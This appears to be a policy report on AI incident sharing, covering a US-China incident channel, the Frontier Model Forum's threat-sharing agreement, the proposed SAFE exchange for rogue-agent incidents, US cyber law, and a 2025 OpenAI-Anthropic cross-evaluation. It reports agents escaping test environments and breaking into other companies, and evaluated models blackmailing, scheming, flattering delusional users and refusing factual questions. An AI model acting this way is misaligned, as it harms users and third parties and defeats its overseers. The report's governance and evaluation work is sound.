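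The governments agreed on a practice without settling the abstract question, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Their difference in terminology could still cause trouble. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the administration uses its term for AI in general. The White House says the term describes "the applicable emerging technologies", but doesn't specify which technologies are applicable. An official who didn't want to report an accident with an older model could argue that the model wasn't SI. An agreed list of reportable events would remove the problem, whatever each side called the technology.

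The Chinese text also records a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two countries may therefore soon have separate lines for AI incidents and military crises. An incident in which an AI system interfered with a military network would seem to call for using both.

Trump made clear that he wanted the agreement to change little. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI development to always remain under human control. Afterwards, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that the American lead was a year or more and that he was "not looking to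 open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human judgment.

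Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement.

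A commitment to human involvement in any military decision is broader than one that covers only major operations. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The broader commitment would seem to forbid this, but the narrower one would not. Neither defines involvement. An officer who approves an operation in the morning has been involved in it, even if software picks every target that afternoon.

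The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The reported remark doesn't mention weapons or armed forces. The White House had not yet released its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported on the meeting. The military understanding therefore rests on Bessent's television interview, which is much weaker support than the Lima statement had.

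Xi may well have agreed to something like the understanding on military AI that the Americans described. He had said in September that AI should stay under human control, in Lima he had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons, and he would have given up very little by agreeing. But the Americans had also announced in September that he had agreed to a new name for AI, and Beijing never quite confirmed that either. Until a Chinese official describes the understanding in similar terms, it is safer to treat it as the American account of a conversation.

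An agreement like this would also be very hard to verify. Governments can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody watching a drone strike from outside can tell whether a person approved it, so either government could break the agreement without the other finding out.

The November session of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. It said their teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics online and in person. This single report names no official as the source of the date, so it shows at most that the governments planned to meet that day.

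The two leaders expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time that year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, which gave both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel before then.

### What the channel still lacks

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that gets onto the internet and locks the admissions system of an American hospital. For a warning to reach Washington in time, the company has to notice and tell a Chinese authority. An official there has to decide that the event is serious enough to report, and has to know whom to contact. The message has to contain information the hospital can use, and someone has to answer any questions the Americans have.

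The governments have settled none of this in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what the threshold for an alert would be or what either side should do after one. Officials may have agreed on more in private. Confidential talks served the American and Soviet navies well, so secrecy about individual notices could be useful. But the companies that will have to supply the information need to know which incidents qualify.

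Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to VOA, the US government broadcaster, that a likely trigger for using the channel is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

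These proposals would produce very different channels. Triolo's trigger would cover the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, although it's hard to see why Washington would need to tell Beijing about an American system attacking an American company. It would not cover the OpenAI model that got into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, because that site was in neither country. A trigger this sensitive could also produce many trivial notices. Chan's trigger would produce few, but it would exclude near misses and require notice only after someone had been harmed.

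Sisson's division raises a different problem, because a government might report its own attack as an accident. A government has good reason to report a real accident caused by one of its companies, as with an accidental nuclear explosion. The receiving side can't easily tell whether a report is true, and may have to rely on whether earlier reports proved true.

EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. His concern suggests a trigger that combines the strengths of Triolo's and Chan's. A government would give notice whenever an AI system under its jurisdiction had affected the other country in a way that country could mistake for an attack, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The 1971 agreement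 on nuclear accidents used a similar test. The government giving notice would still have to guess how the event looked to the other side, but regular meetings would help it guess better.

A trigger can work only if governments hear about incidents. Triolo said the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other only after each had a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

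Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier can't monitor server logs around the clock. Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could handle ordinary notices and pass on the few that a president has to see, but it would be hard to define those in advance.

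Chan suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

A first notice might need to state only when the incident began, which systems the agent had reached, how to recognise its activity and whether it was still running. The sender could provide all of this without explaining how it trained the model. But a description of the agent's activity precise enough to help a hospital block the agent may also show an attacker what worked.

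The September texts do not require a reply, and VOA does not report that any of the three experts proposed requiring one. A reply hardly matters for a simple warning, because a hospital can act on the notice whether or not anyone in Washington acknowledges it. It matters much more when a government finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its networks and wants to know whose it is.

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other about incidents involving its own models. It isn't clear that this covers asking about someone else's models, and China has left American calls on the defence line unanswered before. A rule modelled on the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities could give the receiving government a few hours to confirm receipt and a fixed time to say whether it has found the source, with "we don't know" allowed as an answer.

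### Chips, copying and competition

Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition." If that is true of such agreements in general, they should survive competitive moves that hurt one side, like the one Washington had made four days earlier.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics.

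The summit went ahead anyway. Xi said the two sides should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve, and two days later UDN reported a date for the AI dialogue. At the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, Chinese officials had used the meeting to complain about export controls. This suggests that the 2026 arrangements are better protected from the chip dispute than the 2024 talks were.

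Diplomacy continued despite the competition, but it also had some effect on how the two countries competed. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to American reports, and when reporters asked him about divisions in his administration, he replied that you don't want to insult China just before you get there.

The AI dialogue also shares its leaders and its mechanism with the trade talks. Before the Shenzhen trip, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. In the CNBC interview in which he separated the military understanding from competition, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent is now working hard on both safety talks and export controls, which may reinforce any suspicion Chinese officials had in 2024 that the talks were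 export controls in disguise.

One argument for this arrangement is that Bessent and He know each other, meet often and have the authority to make decisions, which an AI safety specialist might lack. Walking out of the AI dialogue would also put at risk a trade relationship that both sides want to keep. But a tariff dispute could just as easily delay a meeting about AI incidents. A small office with its own meeting schedule would be less exposed to such delays.

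Accusations of model copying also make the separation harder. American developers have accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model to imitate it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. The accusations give American officials a reason to be suspicious of detailed technical questions, since explaining how a model's safeguards failed might help someone exploit or imitate that model. Chinese officials may suspect that the Americans want incident reports to learn what Chinese models can do.

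Bessent's claim holds best for commitments that neither side can exploit commercially. A promise to keep a human in charge of major military operations reveals nothing about either side's models. But the promise is insulated from competition largely because it requires so little. The channel doesn't require anything yet, so the chip rule was a weak test of it. A stronger test would be an embarrassing accident at a leading developer in one country, after which its government would have to decide whether to tell the other.

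### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. At a panel covered by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult for both. He still thought dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

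His reasoning fits what both leaders have said. Trump wants to keep a lead he considers large, so he doesn't want to share much. If China believes it can close the gap, it has little reason to accept restrictions that would preserve the American lead.

But the argument is about agreements that limit or reveal what each side can do, so it applies much less to the improvements the channel needs most. A duty officer, a short form and a deadline for replies would give neither country an advantage in building models. The two countries may be able to improve how the channel is run even if they are close to the limit of the restraint they will accept.

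Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal, and the easiest in the short term, was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

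The two sides have more to discuss now than they did at the Geneva talks, whose failure is the obvious objection to Bresnick because they too were a conversation about risk. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Uncontrollable agents sounded academic to the Chinese delegation in 2024, but by autumn 2026 officials could start from actual break-ins and ask how each government would have handled them. That would also help them decide what should trigger a call, since it is easier to agree that a particular event deserved one than to define a threshold in the abstract.

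Beijing says it is willing to keep talking, but Guo said on 28 September that China also wanted to uphold the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. He called exchanges with the United States integral to a constructive relationship built on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

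Washington is unlikely to follow China to the United Nations. At the APEC summit, Trump urged caution about superintelligence but opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A bilateral channel is about the only arrangement that suits both governments, because Trump can present it as a practical precaution and Xi can present it as part of a stable relationship.

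Beijing's reason for valuing the dialogue could also be a weakness, since China has withdrawn from military contacts in protest before. The maritime consultations it cancelled in 2022 have since resumed. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In Shanghai, the two sides reviewed a year of encounters under their existing rules and agreed on topics for 2027. These meetings took place in a year of friendly summits, so they don't show that the consultations, or an AI dialogue modelled on them, would survive a period of worse relations.

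## The Frontier Model Forum: developers sharing threats and vulnerabilities

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum as a non-profit in July 2023 and asked it to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members' March 2025 information-sharing agreement so far covers only these six companies.

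### Members and outsiders

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The safety requirement probably makes members more willing to share information, since a careless recipient could leak a working attack.

It also tends to exclude the companies that most need the information. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). None of the three is among the six companies listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, though they may never have applied. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, so a company outside the Forum could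 keep running a model with a weakness that the six members have already fixed.

### How the agreement came about

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define what the firms could share and to set up legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing carries legal risks because competitors who exchange information can violate competition law, and a company that describes a flaw in its own model creates a written admission.

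The Forum also tried out the idea on material that members were publishing anyway, which required little of them but tested whether the right people could reach each other. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. It did the same with OpenAI's threat reports.

### What the firms may share

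The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Information must also fit one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended working. One firm might find that its model answers a forbidden question when the user spreads it over several innocent-looking messages. The others can then try the same thing on their own models.
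- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might describe a group that is trying to steal its model and list the network addresses the group uses, so that the others can search their own records for them.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. A firm's tests might show that a new model can carry out most of a cyberattack without human help. Other firms would then have a reason to test for the same ability.

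A firm loses very little by warning the others about a common attacker. Admitting a flaw is more awkward, though the firm can fix it first. A dangerous capability is probably the hardest thing to disclose, since disclosing it also reveals to competitors how good an unreleased model is. The agreement should therefore work best for threats and worst for capabilities of concern.

### What recipients may do with it

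Only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. For example, a member may use the information to detect attacks, test its models, strengthen their safeguards and plan its response to incidents. It may also use the information to develop models, for instance by generating artificial training examples that correct a known safety gap.

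These limits are hard to police. Making a model resist a newly discovered jailbreak makes it safer, but also easier to sell to a customer such as a bank. An engineer might also learn from a safety notice that a competitor's model can now do something her own company's model cannot, and she can't forget this when she helps decide what to build next. That would be a commercial use of safety information, but the competitor would almost certainly not detect it.

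The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that it could connect the teams who build particular defences and give them information they can act on. It warns that a broad mandate can overwhelm recipients with messages that have no clear relevance to their work. A narrow scope also suits the companies because it leaves out most of what they would rather keep to themselves.

The Forum has described the agreement but has not published its text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member ever has to share information, how soon it must do so, who inside each company may read a notice, or what happens to a firm that misuses one. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, so a member can probably withhold information without breaking it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) reports that the published information is unclear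 about how the agreement works and how much firms use it.

### What the firms have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the Forum had drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology or computer security whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful.

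The jailbreak repositories are the best sign that the agreement has some depth, because members have probably shared material they would otherwise have kept private. A company may publish a single jailbreak once it has a fix, but it has good reason not to publish a whole collection.

None of the Forum's examples of shared material is about a dangerous capability. This fits the expectation that firms share least about dangerous capabilities, but it is weak evidence, because the Forum would also have good security reasons to omit such an example from a public update.

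In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements across the member firms, but it didn't describe any of them. On 4 June its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that all six members had joined the voluntary "side agreement" and explained its purpose, but he gave no figures on its use.

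All these claims come from the Forum, which depends on its members for support. No outside body appears to have measured how often firms use the agreement or what they have changed because of it. The Forum could, without helping attackers, publish basic figures such as how many notices members sent in a year, how many led a recipient to fix something, and how long a firm typically waited before telling the others.

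In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, which gave both developers a clear occasion to use the agreement. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and a warning from one about how its test environment had failed could have helped the other check its own. Nothing public shows whether either sent one. On 10 September, the newest item about the agreement on the Forum's *Publications* page was still the brief from May.

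Governments receive nothing through the members' agreement. Meserole told Congress that policymakers had known little about the trend in AI cyber capabilities, and that the latest models should not have surprised anyone. He said many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government, and he urged lawmakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. In May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. In February, it had announced a plan to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, but by September its publications page listed no results.

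### Copying by Chinese competitors

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaches a developer's terms of service. Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

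Sharing could plausibly help companies detect copying. Someone trying to copy a model needs many answers and can collect them through many accounts at several companies, so each company sees only part of the activity. If one company recognises the pattern and describes it to the others, they can look for it too.

The Forum had already objected to this kind of copying on safety grounds. On 23 February its *Adversarial Distillation* argued that a copier can reproduce a model's core capabilities without necessarily reproducing its safety measures. In June Meserole warned that rival states could use such copying to speed up their own AI development, and that attackers linked to those states could use the results against the United States. If a copier then released its model openly, criminals anywhere could use it without safeguards.

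This safety argument is reasonable, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if the argument were wrong. If a Chinese firm copied an American model and gave the copy excellent safeguards, much of the safety argument would no longer apply, but the American developer would still face a cheaper competitor trained on its own product. The safety argument would also apply to an American start-up that copied a model and removed the safeguards, but Bloomberg's report concerns Chinese competitors.

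The new use also fits the published agreement only loosely. The "threats" category covers unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. Someone who copies a model may be a paying customer breaking the terms of service, and it is debatable whether that counts as unauthorised access. When the Forum described its categories again in May, it didn't mention distillation. The members' lawyers also seem unsure what the law allows. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and a footnote in the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) adds that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

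The agreement seems to be expanding towards commercial defence. The sharing can still help public safety, since blocking one account can protect both a company's revenue and a hospital. But this cooperation requires little of the participants, because each company gains when another catches someone copying a model, and none has to reveal a failure of its own safeguards.

It may also limit who can join the Forum, which wants to bring in more frontier developers. A Chinese developer would have trouble joining a group whose members exchange methods for catching Chinese copiers. DeepSeek, which OpenAI has accused of distillation, could probably benefit from what the members know about jailbreaks, and so could anyone exposed to its models. But the members have an obvious reason not to trust DeepSeek with the other information they share.

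### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Another group of companies has proposed asking its members to report their own failures. On 4 August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. Hugging Face had a direct interest because OpenAI's models had just broken into its systems.

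According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require members to report events such as an AI system getting into another organisation's computers without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses. These requirements would apply whatever a company's intentions, even if it believed its agent was attacking a simulation.

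| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in March 2025 | Published for comment in August 2026 |
| Participants | Six large developers | Open to developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, researchers and others |
| Subject | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Incidents involving AI agents, and some near misses |
| Deadlines | None published | Several, from immediate notice to 90 days |
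| Role of governments | None in the members' exchange | Observers without control |

Suppose a company's agent leaves a test environment and copies files from a supplier. Under the draft, the company would tell the supplier as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that companies would also have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, and that security, legal and investigative constraints could limit the 30-day report.

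The company would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions and permissions and a record of its actions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. For example, if ten companies reported that an agent had found the same kind of forgotten password, SAFE could publish a test for it.

SAFE's timetable mostly avoids the unrealistic deadlines that the Frontier Model Forum has warned against, because companies can file the first report before anyone understands what happened. But the draft departs from the Forum's view that sharing and reporting need separate designs. Although companies would join SAFE voluntarily, members would face defined triggers and deadlines much like those in a reporting law.

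The strongest argument for a new scheme is that existing ones handle agents badly. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this case in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they can give it an identifying number and the vendor can issue a fix. When an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be nothing to number or fix, and the agent may behave differently the next time. Krell expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, because nobody publishes these.

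This partly answers Meserole's preference for existing channels. The Forum's existing channel covers model autonomy, but only six companies use it, and most of the organisations an agent might break into are not among them. A hospital that has never trained a model, for example, still needs to know if an agent has reached its records.

SAFE has the opposite gap in membership. The alliance has more than 120 organisations, but Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to it. A company that deploys one of their models could report what it saw, but not what happened during the developer's own tests before release, where the summer's most serious incidents began.

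Giving SAFE what it asks for would also be risky for a company. Axios reports that the draft has no formal safe harbour, a rule that would shield a company from legal consequences when it voluntarily discloses an incident. A lawyer suing over a stolen database would want the record of every action the agent took and the company's explanation of what it had overlooked. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but he was promoting the proposal on behalf of one of the companies drafting it, and no one had yet had to file a report.

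The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary, confidential system run by NASA. The comparison fits SAFE's confidential first report much better than its public one. A company that expects to publish within a month will probably have its lawyers check the confidential report too, and they are likely to remove some of the candid detail that would help others learn from a near miss.

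In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, and Nvidia stepped back so that no single vendor would steer it. Techzine still described SAFE at that point as something the alliance was expected to produce. Until SAFE starts taking reports, the draft shows what its supporters consider desirable but not what they will disclose.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some of the protection that SAFE lacks. It protects companies that share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose and follow its requirements. Cyber threat indicators are, roughly, details that help someone recognise an attack or the weakness it exploits, and defensive measures are steps that counter either one.

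*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Act limits companies' liability for sharing this material, using defensive measures and monitoring networks, and that it gives them some protection under competition law. The *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lists further safeguards for information that a company gives the government: the company keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information, the public can't obtain the material through a freedom of information request, and regulators may not use it for enforcement.

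These protections address the fears that make companies keep quiet. If a bank finds malicious software on its network, it can send the details to other banks and the government without worrying that its warning will be used as evidence against it.

But Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, and it has since lapsed twice, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November 2026. A temporary measure moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

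The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Two disputes are holding up the extension in the Senate, neither of them about whether companies should warn each other of attacks. The Senate hasn't begun debating its own defence bill. A vote to start failed in July, when Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

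An expiring law is a poor basis for a permanent exchange between AI developers, because a lawyer who approves the exchange in November can't promise the same legal protection in January. Wiley Rein advises companies to consider other safeguards, such as contract terms. A contract can require participants to keep information secret, but it can't stop an outsider from suing or a regulator from opening a case.

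Even while the Act is in force, it probably covers AI failures unevenly. If an agent breaks into a company's server through an unknown software flaw, a description of the flaw and how to recognise the agent's activity looks much like an ordinary cyber threat indicator. The operator's explanation of why it gave the agent too much freedom looks much less like one, although other operators could learn more from that explanation.

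A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue that it defeats a security control, but the potential harm is biological, and nobody has attacked a computer network. A test result showing that an unreleased model could run a cyberattack by itself doesn't describe an attack. Of the Forum's three categories, the Act therefore seems to fit threats best and capabilities of concern worst.

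The federal government's newest sharing scheme, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, collects and checks software vulnerabilities that AI models have discovered and helps to get them fixed. This is close to the kind of information the Act was written for, and it differs from reports about failures of the models themselves. Even so, Wiley Rein tells companies to check whether the Act fully covers their participation. Developers sharing jailbreaks or test results have more reason to check.

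The House's renewal would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity purposes. This could settle some questions about companies that defend their networks with AI. A developer unsure whether it can safely disclose that its own agent escaped would need a different amendment, one that protects information about AI failures even when there was no attack.

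## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

Members of the Frontier Model Forum learn only what a rival chooses to tell them about its model. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August.

The tested models are long out of date. By late 2026 the newest ones included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The 2025 figures are now useful mainly as a record of what two competitors could learn about each other and were willing to publish.

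### What each company tested

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming |
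| Main method | An AI agent that plays the user in long simulated conversations | Internal test sets, and 13 simulated tasks designed with the evaluator Apollo Research |

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters that run outside its own models and block dangerous requests or answers. Testers could then see how the models themselves behaved, even where a filter might have blocked the request or answer for an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude.

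The two companies had nominally equal access to each other's models, but in practice OpenAI had slightly more. OpenAI could read and quote the reasoning that Opus 4 wrote out before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also skipped o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

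### Misuse and flattery

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4, trained only to be helpful, to invent situations and play the people in them. This model held roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, starting from 250 written prompts. A second copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging.

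Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including violent crime, when their instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In a separate experiment, another agent made 50 attempts to draw harmful answers from each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models.

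The summary at the top of Anthropic's report says that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. Further down, the report lists o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models that did worse on many measures. The summary therefore gives a better impression of o4-mini than the detailed results justify.

Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattering users. The worrying cases involved simulated users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. A model would typically question the delusion and suggest getting help, then start encouraging it a few turns later. All the models, including o3, did this at times, but it was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

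Anthropic also checked for excessive caution. In its extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of conversations, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1 percent. In a fictional scenario that tested whether a model would use blackmail, o3 did so in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had to alter that test for these two models, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for Claude.

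### Refusals and factual errors

OpenAI (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions in its tests of factual accuracy, in which the models could not search the web. On short factual questions about history, both models refused about a third. On those about music, Opus 4 refused 62 percent and Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent. Of the music questions they answered, Opus 4 got half wrong and Sonnet 4 got three quarters wrong.

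OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer. They got more questions right in total than the two Claude models, but also many more wrong. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 as for the Claude models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model answers 30 of 100 hard questions and gets 15 right, while another answers 98 and gets 49 right. Each is right on half the questions it answers. The first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives 49, but the second also gives more than three times as many correct ones. A tester can therefore decide which model wins by choosing whether to count wrong answers or correct ones. OpenAI reported both sides of this trade-off.

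To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as translating it into another language or pretending the interest was historical. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the automatic grader, which tended to mark polite redirections as compliance. All four models did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

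The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of whether they would give away a password.

The 13 simulated tasks tested for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberately underperforming and cheating on a goal. In one, an agent gains access to a restricted tool by promising not to use it, then finds that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

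### Why the exchange was possible

Only two companies took part, and each gave the other roughly what it received. The tests took a few weeks, and both companies knew that the results would be published together. If either had withheld its report, the other would have noticed at once, which removes most of the gain from cheating in a repeated game where each company chooses whether to share or withhold. They also showed each other their results before publication to prevent serious misunderstandings. Anthropic credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who worked for neither company, with helping to arrange the exercise.

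The exchange was also easier to agree to because each company gave up little. The models were already on sale, so neither revealed an unreleased product. Relaxing the filters was the main concession, and probably the part that neither would otherwise have offered a competitor.

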